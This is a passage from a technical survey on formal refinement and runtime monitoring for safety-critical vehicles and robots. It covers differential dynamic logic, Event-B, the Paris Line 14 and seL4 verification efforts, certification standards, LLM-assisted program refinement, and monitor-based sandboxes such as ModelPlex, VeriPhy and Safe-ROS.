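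Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, use this difference to identify a class of reachability statements, and they prove that every true statement in the class is provable in differential dynamic logic. Roughly, the claims must use strict inequalities such as x > 0, and the assumptions must use non-strict ones such as x ≥ 0. Earlier completeness theorems for the logic either relied on a hypothetical oracle for undecidable questions or covered only special classes of systems and properties.

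The proof replaces continuous motion with a series of short straight steps and tracks an upper bound ε on the accumulated error. The approximate path must then reach a point whose entire ε-neighbourhood lies in the target. Strict inequalities guarantee that the target has no isolated points or edges that only an exact path could hit, so sufficiently short steps will succeed. The conclusion applies to the exact system, as the tolerance appears only in the proof.

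The theorem covers statements of the form ⟨α⟩φ with any number of loops, but it does not allow loops inside [α]φ. This is a serious limitation for a safety-critical car, because a safety claim about a controller that runs repeatedly has a loop inside [α]φ. The restriction is necessary because a loop that counts upwards could express statements about all whole numbers, and no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind. The theorem also establishes that some disturbance is small enough to be harmless, but not how large a disturbance the system can withstand, so engineers with a sensor error of 2 m still have to calculate an explicit margin. Abou El Wafa and Platzer describe how an automatic proof procedure based on the theorem would work, but they have not yet built one.

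### Continuous motion in Event-B

Event-B's own logic cannot express differential equations, so researchers have extended the method in two ways. Hybrid Event-B adds events for continuous motion alongside the usual discrete ones. The other approach keeps the usual events and adds a theory, which is a library of definitions and axioms about differential equations. With either extension, engineers can still refine their models step by step and use Rodin to generate the proof obligations.

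According to Prebet and Platzer's 2024 paper, which compares their own method with a rival, Hybrid Event-B represents a continuous motion by the invariants that engineers assume it satisfies, whereas differential refinement logic derives these invariants from the equations. For the braking car, a modeller could attach the invariant v² ≤ 8d to the braking event. If the brakes delivered only 3 m/s², the correct relation would be v² ≤ 6d. A proof that assumed v² ≤ 8d would still succeed, but one that started from v′ = −3 would fail.

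Event-B has an advantage when the variables change from one model to the next, because its gluing invariants can link an abstract position to, say, a track section and an offset within it. The formula α ≤ β compares programs over the same variables, so each new variable needs a ghost refinement.

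## From the last model to running code

The hybrid programs and Event-B machines discussed so far use constructs that processors lack, such as real numbers, sets of points and choices the engineers have left open. The last step of a development replaces these with machine arithmetic, data structures and instructions. A mistake in this step can leave the code without the properties proved for the models, so this step needs a refinement proof too.

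### Sets, numbers and open choices

The railway magazine Le Rail (2021) illustrates the change of data with a rule for driverless metros. In the abstract model, the train and a forbidden zone are both sets of positions along the track, and the emergency brake must be on exactly when

train ∩ zone ≠ ∅.

In the concrete model, integers and comparisons replace the sets and the intersection. Suppose the train extends from r (its rear) to f (its front), and the zone from a to b. The gluing invariant links each set to its two end points, and the test becomes

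r ≤ b ∧ a ≤ f.

To prove the two tests equivalent, first suppose that some position x lies in both sets. Then r ≤ x ≤ b and a ≤ x ≤ f, so the comparison succeeds. Conversely, if the comparison succeeds, the larger of r and a lies in both sets, provided that r ≤ f and a ≤ b. The engineers therefore need a further invariant that the program never stores the two ends of a train or zone in the wrong order.

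Machine arithmetic can also cause much larger errors. Suppose the driverless car's computer stores its speed in cm/s as a 16-bit integer, which can hold values up to 32,767. At 20 m/s, v² is 4,000,000, which doesn't fit, and a processor that keeps only the last 16 bits gets 2,304. Dividing by 2b, which is 800 cm/s², gives a stopping distance of 2 cm instead of 50 m.

To rule this out, engineers can prove that every intermediate result fits its range, or they can use finite numbers in the abstract model from the start. They also have to control rounding direction. Integer division usually rounds down, which would let the car brake up to a centimetre too late, so the program should round up. Floating-point rounding can err in either direction. One remedy, used by the tool chain VeriPhy, is to compute an interval that certainly contains the true value and act on its less favourable end.

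### Deriving a program from its specification

Back and Morgan's refinement rules deal with the choices that remain open. Morgan writes a specification as

x : [pre, post].

It stands for any program that changes only x and that, if it starts in a state where pre holds, terminates in a state where post holds. Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*, set out the main rules for replacing such a specification with something more concrete:

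- Strengthen the postcondition: use post′ instead of post, if post′ implies post.
- Weaken the precondition: use pre′ instead of pre, if pre implies pre′.
- Sequence: use x : [pre, mid] followed by x : [mid, post], for a suitable condition mid.
- Assignment: use x := E, if pre implies post with E in place of x.
- Alternation: split the task into cases, if pre implies that at least one case applies.
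- Iteration: replace x : [I, I ∧ ¬G] with a loop that repeats x : [I ∧ G, I ∧ 0 ≤ V < V₀] while G holds. I is an invariant, V is a whole-number variant and V₀ is its value before each repetition.

Suppose the car has d whole metres left before the mark and needs a speed limit v, in whole metres per second, from which it can still stop. With b = 4 m/s², the specification is

v : [d ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 8d].

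The assignment v := 0 satisfies this, but the car would never move. We can use the freedom in the specification better by strengthening the postcondition to ask for the highest safe speed:

v : [d ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 8d < (v + 1)²].

The rest of the derivation takes four steps:

1. Choose the invariant I as v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 8d, and the loop condition G as (v + 1)² ≤ 8d. The postcondition is then I ∧ ¬G.
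2. Split the task into v : [d ≥ 0, I] and v : [I, I ∧ ¬G].
3. Replace the first part with v := 0. The assignment rule requires that d ≥ 0 implies 0 ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ 8d, which it does.
4. Replace the second part with a loop whose variant is 8d − v² and whose body is v := v + 1. After the assignment, the invariant requires (v + 1)² ≤ 8d, which is exactly G. For the same reason, the variant is still at least zero, and it has fallen by 2v + 1.

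The program is

```
v := 0;
while (v + 1)² ≤ 8d do v := v + 1
```

For d = 30, it stops at v = 15, because 15² = 225 is at most 240 and 16² = 256 is not.

These rules are stricter than Event-B's standard obligations because the final program must terminate and produce the required result from every state that the precondition allows. A program that does nothing would fail unless doing nothing met the postcondition.

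On a 16-bit machine, the calculation is correct only up to d = 4,095, where 8d is 32,760 and the loop's last comparison uses 181² = 32,761. We can't add d ≤ 4,095 to the precondition, because refinement may only weaken it. The engineers can instead treat any larger distance as 4,095 m. The resulting limit is safe but no longer the highest possible, so it meets the first specification but not the strengthened one. Otherwise, they must return to the first model and state there how far ahead the mark can be.

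### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

Few engineers derive large programs by hand in this way. Instead, they may let a tool generate the code from the last model, or write the code separately and prove that it refines the model. Generated code tends to be slower, and Bílý and colleagues point out that programmers who optimise it by hand lose the guarantee that it refines the model.

Driverless trains have run on Line 14 of the Paris Métro since October 1998. Its control system, METEOR, gives each train a target that it must not pass, like the mark on the road for our car. The supplier, Matra Transport International, developed the safety-critical software with Abrial's B method and generated the code. The last models in a B development use a restricted language that a tool can translate directly into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems.

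Boulanger and Gallardo (2000) report in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* that the B model had 1,150 components and about 115,000 lines. The developers discharged all 27,800 of its proof obligations. The translator produced about 86,000 lines of Ada, or 150,000 with the data on track and trains. Abrial reported in 2006 that the prover handled all but 8.1% of the obligations automatically, and that people had to guide it on the rest, which took about seven person-months. A later B project of similar size had 23,000 obligations, 83% of which were proved automatically.

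People also refined the METEOR models by hand. But for the Canarsie Line in New York, a tool derived 75% of the concrete model from the abstract one, according to Le Rail.

Because of the proofs, Matra dropped unit tests, which check single components, and integration tests, which check how components work together. It kept only functional tests of the finished software.

Supporters of the B method often say that nobody found a bug in the Line 14 software after the proofs, and that it was still at version 1.0 more than ten years after the line opened. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), by the toolmaker CLEARSY, quotes a 1998 remark by an official at RATP, the operator, that "the software was almost perfect the first time".

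RATP's own validation team reported more problems after modelling the safety functions again with a different method and running more than 5,000 tests on a simulated line. Boulanger and Gallardo count 400 safety-related criticisms of the specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions. The developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before releasing the final version.

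The two accounts are compatible. The team worked in parallel with the developers, so some anomalies may have come from versions without finished proofs. Others may have been errors in translating the requirements into the B model, which the proofs could not detect. Boulanger and Gallardo do not sort the 110 anomalies by cause, so we can't tell how many were in proved code. Either way, the record supports dropping unit tests much more strongly than dropping independent validation.

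The track data also needed separate checks, because the proofs covered generic code and assumed certain facts about the data, such as how sections of track connect. RATP's team tested these assumptions by converting the generated data back to its original form and comparing the result with the original. The comparison alone exposed many errors.

### The seL4 kernel

The developers of seL4 took the other route and wrote the code by hand. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs run and which memory and devices each may use. In 2009 its developers completed a proof, in the interactive prover Isabelle/HOL, that its C code refines an abstract specification. There is one more level in between, and the choice of the next thread (a running program or part of one) shows how the levels differ:

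| Level | Size | Choice of the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | Any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines, translated from a prototype of 5,700 lines | A search through queues, starting with the highest priority |
| C code | 8,700 lines | The same search, with pointers and arrays |

The representation of data also changes between levels. The record of which access rights derive from which others is a tree in the abstract specification and a doubly linked list at the levels below. The abstract specification already uses 32-bit integers, so limits on the size of numbers appear there before they appear in the C code.

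Both refinement proofs are forward simulations. They also show that every kernel call terminates, so no program's request can cause an endless loop in the kernel.

The proofs took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The complete proof script has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. The step from the abstract to the executable specification took 8 person-years, and 80% of that effort went into invariants, of which there are more than 150 on the various levels. The step to C took less than 3 person-years because the team needed almost no new invariants.

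Before the C proof started, students had used the kernel and other developers had begun to move it to a second type of processor. This work uncovered 16 defects, and the proof uncovered another 144. In one of the 144, the hardware used the value 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but part of the code checked for zero instead. Most of the others were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or changes that someone had forgotten to copy from one level to another. Developers had already removed the deeper mistakes in the algorithms during the first proof.

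Changes to a proved kernel can require a lot of new proof work. Adding a new kind of access right for replies to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but the developers needed about a person-year to repair the proof because the change broke many invariants. Local optimisations took little effort to verify again.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code, while users and developers have found small defects in every class of its unverified code. The comparison is fairly strong evidence for the proofs because both kinds of code belong to the same kernel, though it relies on the project's own account.

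### An attack on a helicopter

Writing 23 lines of proof for each line of code would be impractical for a whole aircraft. Borde (2019), in *Architecture Models Refinements for Software Development of Critical Real-time Embedded Systems*, puts the Boeing 787's software at about 10 million lines. The US defence research agency DARPA tried a strategy that required less proof in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, in which engineers verified the most critical parts and isolated the rest.

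They worked on a quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA says its attack team (the "Red Team") could take over the aircraft remotely at the start.

Fisher describes the new design in *Formal Methods at Scale*. Tools generated the flight-control computer's C code, along with proof obligations, from specialised languages. The mission computer, which directed the flight-control computer and communicated with the ground, ran seL4 with two partitions. One contained all the security-critical code, and the other contained the Linux operating system and the camera software.

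The Red Team was allowed to place its own code in the camera partition. It had six weeks and more access to the network than real attackers could expect, according to a magazine article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, but it could not break out of the partition or disrupt the helicopter's operation. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter still flew its course autonomously and the safety pilot never touched the controls. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and Gernot Heiser (2021) reported for the seL4 team that the hackers also failed.

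The tests are good evidence for isolation, which is what the engineers had proved. Little Bird could fly safely without its camera, but a driverless car needs its camera to drive safely, and an attacker who controlled the camera software could hide a pedestrian without leaving the partition. Isolation also doesn't block harmful commands that arrive through a permitted channel. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack on drones that neither the HACMS approach nor runtime monitoring can stop alone, and points to security flaws in MAVLink, a widely used protocol for drone commands.

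### What the engineers still have to trust

The 2009 seL4 proof ended at the C code, so users had to trust the compiler. Compilation is one more refinement step, with machine code as the concrete program, and there are two ways to verify it. The developers of CompCert proved that their compiler preserves the meaning of any C program it compiles. The seL4 team instead uses automatic tools to check the machine code that an ordinary compiler produces for the kernel. On processors that these tools support, users no longer have to trust the compiler.

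Testing supports the first approach. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, a 2011 study quoted in the seL4 paper, used the tool Csmith to generate random C programs and looked for compiled programs that gave wrong results. It found such errors in every compiler it tested except the then-current development version of CompCert, which it tested for about six years of processor time. But CompCert's theorem covers only programs whose behaviour the C language defines. If a program reads past the end of an array, the compiler may do anything with it.

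seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains below the compiler. The main items are:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and similar amounts on others
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
- the hardware, including the correct management of its caches
- devices that write directly to memory without going through the processor

The last item matters in autonomous vehicles because cameras, network cards and graphics processors usually work this way. A faulty driver could make such a device overwrite the kernel. Ordinary drivers can run as isolated programs, but with these devices the proof holds only if someone also verifies the driver.

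Time is missing from most of these proofs. seL4's proof that a call terminates puts no limit on how long it takes, and CompCert preserves what a program computes but not how fast. The braking controller in the previous section was safe only if it ran at least every T seconds, so the engineers need a separate analysis of the slowest possible run on the chosen processor. (Time also matters for secrets. The proof that seL4 prevents leaks between programs does not cover leaks through timing.)

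Borde explains that an early timing analysis can become invalid because the code contains details that the model left out, and these take time to run. Engineers can allow a large margin, but a computer that is busy only 20% of the time is a poor use of weight and money. Borde's method therefore adds the missing details, such as how two tasks exchange data, in steps and repeats the timing analysis after each step on a model close to the final code.

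### What certification authorities accept

Before a train or an aircraft can enter service, its makers must convince an authority that the software is safe. European railway standards classify functions by safety integrity level (SIL) and "highly recommend" formal methods for the two highest levels, SIL 3 and SIL 4 (Leuschel, 2021, *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*). *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) describes platform door controllers at these levels. French authorities qualified the controllers based on a development that began with a proved formal model, whose guarantee holds as long as no component fails.

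The aviation standard DO-178C defines five software levels. For Level A, where a failure may destroy the aircraft, it sets 71 objectives. Requirements at each level of detail must comply with those above them and be traceable to them. A supplement, DO-333, explains how formal proofs can count towards these objectives. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, the method of analysis must be sound, and the applicant must justify every assumption. A refinement proof that meets these conditions can replace some reviews and tests as evidence of compliance. Tests on the actual computer are still necessary, because a proof about a model can't confirm its assumptions about the hardware.

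The tools need approval too. For Level A software, a tool that generates flight code has to meet the strictest of five qualification levels, because an error in it could put a fault into the aircraft. A prover that only replaces other checks has to meet the second-lowest level. The seL4 project says nobody seems to have qualified Isabelle/HOL for aviation yet, but expects that it could meet the requirements.

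ISO 26262, the standard for cars, is less strict. It recommends formal verification for its two highest risk classes, but defines the term loosely enough to include testing against a formal specification.

Tracing is weaker than refinement because a trace link only records which requirement a piece of code belongs to. In the first section, the software had to command full braking by the time the distance reading fell to v²/8 + 2 m. If a programmer mistakenly writes a minus sign instead of the plus, a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at a reading of 48 m instead of 52 m, but the link from the code to the requirement is still correct. A refinement proof would fail because the code allows the car to continue without full braking between 52 m and 48 m, which the specification forbids.

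*A journey with ASMETA from requirements to code* (Arcaini, Bonfanti and colleagues, 2024) describes a car's lights and cruise control in a chain of nine models, from which a tool can generate C++ code. The models reuse names from the requirements document so that readers can trace each rule, and ASMETA also has a tool that checks refinement steps automatically. One requirement concerns speeds below 20 km/h, which the model expresses as `current_Speed < 200`, presumably because speed is stored in tenths of a km/h. If someone wrote 20 instead of 200, the limit would be 2 km/h, but the names would still match the requirements. A refinement check would catch this error in a later model, but in the first model only a comparison with the requirements could reveal it.

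One advantage of tracing is that it can reveal a requirement missing from the abstract model. A refinement proof only compares models with each other, so authorities have good reason to ask for both.

### Language models that choose refinement rules

The rules for deriving programs suit language models well, because a prover can check each step. Cai and colleagues show what can go wrong without such checks. They asked GPT-4 and the coding assistant Copilot for a program that computes the square root of N. Both wrote programs that search for the root between 0 and N, which fails for N below 1 (the root of 0.25 is 0.5). After a prompt about this error, GPT-4 wrote a program that starts from a value x above the root and repeatedly replaces x with (x + N/x)/2 until x² is no longer greater than N. This program never stops for N = 5.

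The program does not stop because no whole-number variant decreases with every repetition. Cai and colleagues blame floating-point rounding, which leaves x stuck slightly above the root. But the program would not stop with exact real numbers either, since x would keep getting closer to √5 without reaching it.

In their tool, a person writes the precondition and postcondition. The language model picks a refinement rule and fills in what the rule needs, such as a loop's invariant or the right-hand side of an assignment. The tool then generates the rule's side condition, and automatic provers try to prove it. If they fail, the language model gets the error message and tries again. After several failures, the tool goes back a step and has the model pick a different rule.

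In loops over floating-point numbers, the tool adds a check that the variant has changed after each repetition. The square root program would then stop with an error instead of running forever, but a car's controller would still need to handle that error safely.

Refine4LLM, the version in *Automated program refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2025), can also learn new refinement rules. On benchmarks for refinement and for language models, it produced more robust code than the best existing methods and took less time for refinement and verification. The benchmark for the earlier version came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, so the evidence covers small functions and not anything as large as a kernel. *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering* tests a smaller role for language models, which fill in steps of a refinement that a person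 develops in the tool WebCorC.

These experiments are weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. According to the documentation for *Refine4LLM*, its tests used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from January 2024. The results for newer models in the TLA-Verus study, from the section on liveness, are better evidence, although those models wrote proofs about specifications, not code. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) applies stepwise refinement with language models to hardware, which the seL4 proofs assume is correct. It works on register-transfer-level designs, which describe how a circuit moves and processes data from one clock tick to the next.

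Language models could greatly reduce the work of proving properties of systems code. Most of the work in seL4's first refinement step went into finding and proving invariants. A language model can safely generate candidate invariants because, as with Event-B Agent, a wrong one only makes the proof fail.

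## Runtime monitors as the link between model and machine

A full proof like seL4's is impractical for a driverless car, whose software is much larger and may include neural networks. Even a proof covering every line of code would not cover the brakes or the road. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) points out that nobody can prove that a physical system refines a model, because no physical system is known exactly.

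A runtime monitor compares each step the system takes while running with the steps the verified model allows. As long as every step passes, the run so far is also a run of the model, and the model's safety proof covers it. The argument is the same induction as in forward simulation, but the monitor checks only the steps that happen, whereas a refinement proof covers every possible step in advance.

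A useful monitor has to catch a bad step while the invariant still holds, so it has to check the step as well as the state. For the car that must stop before a mark, a monitor that checked only the requirement would raise the alarm as the car crossed the mark. Checking the invariant v² ≤ 8d would raise it earlier, but still too late, because once the invariant fails, braking at 4 m/s² no longer stops the car before the mark.

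### Turning a control envelope into a test

ModelPlex is a method for deriving such tests from a verified hybrid program. We can follow it on the one-line controller from the section on continuous motion, which keeps a car's position p above zero by choosing its velocity v at least every T seconds. With the clock reset included, its control envelope is

v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0.

Let p, v and t be the values before the controller runs, and p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ the values afterwards. The monitor has to decide whether the envelope has a run that leads from the old values to the new ones:

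⟨v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0⟩(p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

The formula uses the diamond because one run is enough to explain what the controller did. A car's computer can't evaluate it directly, since v := * stands for infinitely many choices. KeYmaera X therefore simplifies it before the car drives:

1. The assignment v := * becomes "there is a v such that".
2. The test becomes a condition on that v, namely p + Tv > 0.
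3. The assignment t := 0 turns t = t⁺ into t⁺ = 0.
4. Since v has to equal v⁺, we can put v⁺ in its place and drop "there is a v".

The result, which Prebet and colleagues give for this car, is plain arithmetic:

p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0

The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a velocity inside the envelope and reset the clock. With the earlier values of p = 3 m and T = 0.5 s, a velocity of −5 m/s passes and −7 m/s fails. The test needs only the controller's input and output, so the controller can be a black box.

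For larger models, ModelPlex tries to prove the diamond formula and collects the conditions it cannot prove. These conditions become the monitor, and the proof steps show that the monitor implies the original formula. Simplifying the monitor can be slow, but evaluating the result takes time proportional to its length. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the method can always produce a monitor if the model has no loops inside its main loop and its differential equations are solvable. They also applied it to earlier models of cruise control, the European train control system and a ground robot.

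### Monitoring the controller and monitoring the environment

A controller monitor checks each of the controller's decisions before the command reaches the motors. If a decision is unsafe, a verified fallback replaces it. This arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, but according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex derives its tests from the verified model, proves them correct and also checks the physical part of the model.

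The test for the physical part, called a model monitor, compares successive sensor readings. For the simple car, the exact version is

p⁺ = p + vt⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T.

If the car is at 3 m and its velocity is −4 m/s, it should be at 1 m half a second later. A reading of 0.6 m does not fit the model. The wheels may have slipped, or the sensor may be wrong. Either way, the safety proof no longer applies, even if the controller worked correctly. If this happens often, the engineers need a better model.

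No real sensor's readings would satisfy the exact equation for long. But the safety proof rarely depends on the exact path, so a looser test can be enough.

### VeriPhy's sandbox

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool chain that turns a verified model into a program for a real machine. Its main example is a small robot in a corridor, at distance d from an obstacle. The controller runs at least once every ε seconds. It may choose any speed up to V if d ≥ εV, and it may always stop the robot.

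VeriPhy wraps an untrusted controller in a program called a sandbox, which repeats five steps:

1. Get a decision from the untrusted controller.
2. Apply the controller monitor, and use the fallback (v := 0) if the decision fails.
3. Send the command to the motors.
4. Read the sensors.
5. Apply the environment monitor, and leave the loop with an error message if the readings fail.

Apart from some bookkeeping, the controller monitor is

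(d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0.

The environment monitor requires that 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺). The second condition is an invariant from the safety proof, which means the robot could keep its speed until the next decision without hitting anything. If the robot starts 6 cm from the obstacle and travels at 25 cm/s, with ε = 0.22 s, it should be 1 cm away after 0.2 s, but the monitor accepts any distance from 0.5 cm upwards. The monitor therefore raises no alarm when the robot drives a little too slowly or the obstacle moves away.

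The sandbox then has to become machine code. VeriPhy's interval arithmetic uses 32-bit integers as bounds. Comparing overlapping intervals gives "unknown", which the program treats as a failed test. The last step uses CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof. The combined theorem guarantees that the machine code keeps the robot safe as long as it reports no violation by the environment. The theorem assumes that the sensor and motor drivers work as specified, that the program has enough memory and that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the sandbox. Users also have to trust the software that solves the arithmetic in the proofs.

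Bohrer and colleagues tested the corridor example on a cheap commercial robot that started 75 cm from an obstacle. One controller was correct, and another jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The robot switched to the fallback about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and stopped about 2.6 cm from it. It also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. This was an easy case because the robot has a top speed of 25 cm/s and stops within about 2.5 cm. A car's model would have to include its braking distance. The tool chain also produced sandboxes for a train and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration, but the hardware trials covered only the robot.

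WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work that supports more kinds of model. It starts from hybrid games, in which the controller and its environment are opposing players.

### Autoware and the ground-robot model

Autoware is an open-source driving system that developers use for research and on real vehicles. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) studies the component that steers and accelerates the car along planned waypoints.

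The study uses two models. The detailed one describes the car with trigonometric functions and treats Autoware's calculations as black boxes. Because KeYmaera X copes badly with such a model, the proofs are about a more abstract one, adapted from an earlier model of a ground robot. It describes the waypoint as seen from the car, at a distance x ahead and y to the left. If the car drives at speed v along an arc of curvature k, with acceleration a, then

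x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a.

On a straight road k is zero, so x shrinks at the car's speed and y stays the same. The abstract controller may choose any k and a that pass two tests. The path test requires the waypoint to lie within a tolerance ε of the arc. The speed test limits the acceleration and requires that the car have enough distance to reach the target speed range before the waypoint.

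Ishii then proves that the abstract model simulates the detailed one if the starting state meets the model's initial condition and the two tests never block a choice that the detailed controller makes. The controller's steps match because the tests allow them, and the motion matches because changing to the car's own coordinates turns one set of equations into the other. In an ordinary refinement proof, the engineers would have to show that the tests never block a choice, but here the monitor checks this for each drive. The proof relates only the two models, so whether the detailed one describes Autoware and its car is an empirical question.

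Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove a safety property and a liveness property of the abstract model. The safety property is that the car stays within the tolerance of its arc, and that its speed is in the target range whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. The liveness property is that, from any reachable state in which the car is moving and the waypoint lies ahead, some sequence of accelerations brings the car to the waypoint at a suitable speed. The liveness proof doesn't show that Autoware chooses such a sequence, and a monitor cannot detect a violation of liveness.

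### What the driving logs showed

Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, once with a simple simulator and once with AWSIM, which has a physics engine. Planning or control failures left 7 tasks without logs in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM. A script cut the remaining logs into overlapping windows, each of which follows the car to the waypoint it was aiming for when the window began. This gave about 2,700 windows for the simple simulator and 2,000 for AWSIM.

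The table gives the percentage of windows in each group, with the simple simulator first and AWSIM second.

| Tolerance in position and speed | Failed the initial condition | Met all constraints and reached the waypoint | Broke a constraint but reached it | Broke a constraint and missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | 9.4 / 11.2 | 83.9 / 77.3 | 1.1 / 1.2 | 5.7 / 10.3 |
| 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | 9.5 / 12.7 | 63.9 / 43.7 | 6.6 / 3.8 | 20.1 / 39.8 |
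| 0.8 m, 0.8 m/s | 9.5 / 11.4 | 84.9 / 80.7 | 1.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 5.6 |
| 0.2 m, 0.2 m/s | 9.5 / 11.2 | 70.4 / 66.5 | 3.0 / 2.8 | 17.2 / 19.5 |
| 0.2 m, 3.2 m/s | 9.4 / 11.1 | 84.6 / 77.7 | 4.5 / 6.4 | 1.5 / 4.8 |

With a position tolerance of 0.2 m and a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s, most alarms were justified, since windows that broke a constraint missed the waypoint far more often than they reached it. Tightening the position tolerance to 0.05 m left fewer than half of the AWSIM windows valid. Loosening the speed tolerance to 3.2 m/s added almost no valid windows and made most of the alarms false. Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its waypoints to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s. The monitor also detected accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s² in the logs, although the controller's settings should have limited them to 1 m/s².

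The car never missed the waypoint in a window where it met all the constraints, at any tolerance. Ishii takes this as confirmation that the monitoring is sound, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the path test almost guarantees the result. On a straight path, the test reduces to |y| < ε, so a car that passes the test as it draws level with the waypoint is within ε of the waypoint. The car could otherwise miss only by stopping short, and Ishii excluded windows that ended before the car reached the waypoint.

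Even at the best-fitting tolerances, the proofs did not cover 16% of the windows on the simple simulator and 23% on AWSIM. Ishii analysed all the logs after the drives, so there was no fallback to take over in those windows. The test needs little enough computation to run during a drive, but Ishii leaves that for later work. Ishii also defers collision avoidance, so the proofs do not rule out a car following its waypoints closely and still hitting a pedestrian.

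### Safe-ROS and a robot for nuclear sites

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor that intervenes. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used framework for connecting robot software, but few of its packages are formally verified at all. Safe-ROS leaves the ROS packages in charge of normal driving and adds a separate safety system that can overrule them. They tried it on a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear stores.

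The chosen requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The safety system is a very small program with a single rule. If an obstacle is too close, it sends the stop command and records that the robot has stopped. Another program passes on the navigation software's speed commands, but replaces them with zero after a stop request.

The team wrote the requirement in FRET and checked the rule with AJPF, a model checker for programs of this type. Because AJPF cannot express deadlines, they replaced "immediately" with "eventually". They verified that whenever the safety system believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. But the rule adds that belief after sending the command, so the proof would succeed even if the wheels kept turning. The team also used the programming language Dafny to prove that a stop request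 always overrides the navigation software. That proof covers only a model of the Python program that does the overriding.

In simulation, the navigation software often drove too close to walls and objects, and the safety system stopped the robot. In a laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. These trials are better evidence that the robot really stops than the proofs are, but the paper reports no systematic fault injection or statistics.

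The 5 cm threshold does not come from a model of the robot's motion. A robot that travels at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 6.25 cm to stop, so a stop command at 5 cm would come too late. In a monitor derived from a control envelope, the threshold would depend on speed and reaction time.

### Warnings that come too late

In the icy-road example, the car is at 20 m/s and 50 m from the mark, and full braking yields 1 m/s² instead of 4. If a model monitor checks the speed every tenth of a second, its first reading shows that the car has slowed by 0.1 m/s instead of at least 0.4. The alarm is correct and almost immediate, but the car now has 48 m left and needs 198 m to stop.

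A controller monitor doesn't have this problem, because it tests a decision before the decision takes effect. For the environment, Mitsch and Platzer propose a prediction monitor. It assumes that the real motion may differ from the model by up to a fixed amount, and accepts a decision only if the invariant holds under the worst such difference until the next cycle. If the simple car's real velocity may differ from the chosen one by up to 0.5 m/s, then at p = 3 m and T = 0.5 s the monitor accepts only velocities above −5.5 m/s, whereas the original test accepted any above −6 m/s.

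This works only if someone can state a bound, and Mitsch and Platzer accept that no guarantee is possible without one. A bound wide enough for ice would make the car cautious on every road. The car's readings also don't test the assumption about the brakes while it is cruising, so engineers could have it brake briefly on the approach, with 200 m to spare, and choose its speed according to the result.

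### Whether the fallback still works

After a controller error, the fallback is still available. Bohrer and colleagues require a proof that the fallback passes the controller monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant, and the earlier checks ensure that the invariant holds. After a violation by the environment, there is no such proof. VeriPhy's sandbox then leaves its loop and hands control to a best-effort recovery routine written by the user.

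A fallback can also satisfy its model and still be unsafe. Stopping keeps a robot from hitting obstacles, but Benjumea and colleagues note that it may leave the robot in a hazardous place, and they call for a safety argument that defines safe states and ways to recover. The pull-over manoeuvre from the Event-B study leaves the car somewhere safer than the middle of a lane, but its proof assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed, so it depends on more assumptions about the environment than an emergency stop does.

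### Readings with errors

A monitor can use only measured values, so the controller monitor should assume the worst-case measurement error. If the simple car's position reading is 3 m and may be wrong by 0.2 m, the test should use 2.8 m, which limits the velocity to above −5.6 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer build sensor error, clock drift and disturbances into the model in this way, so that both the safety proof and the monitor allow for them.

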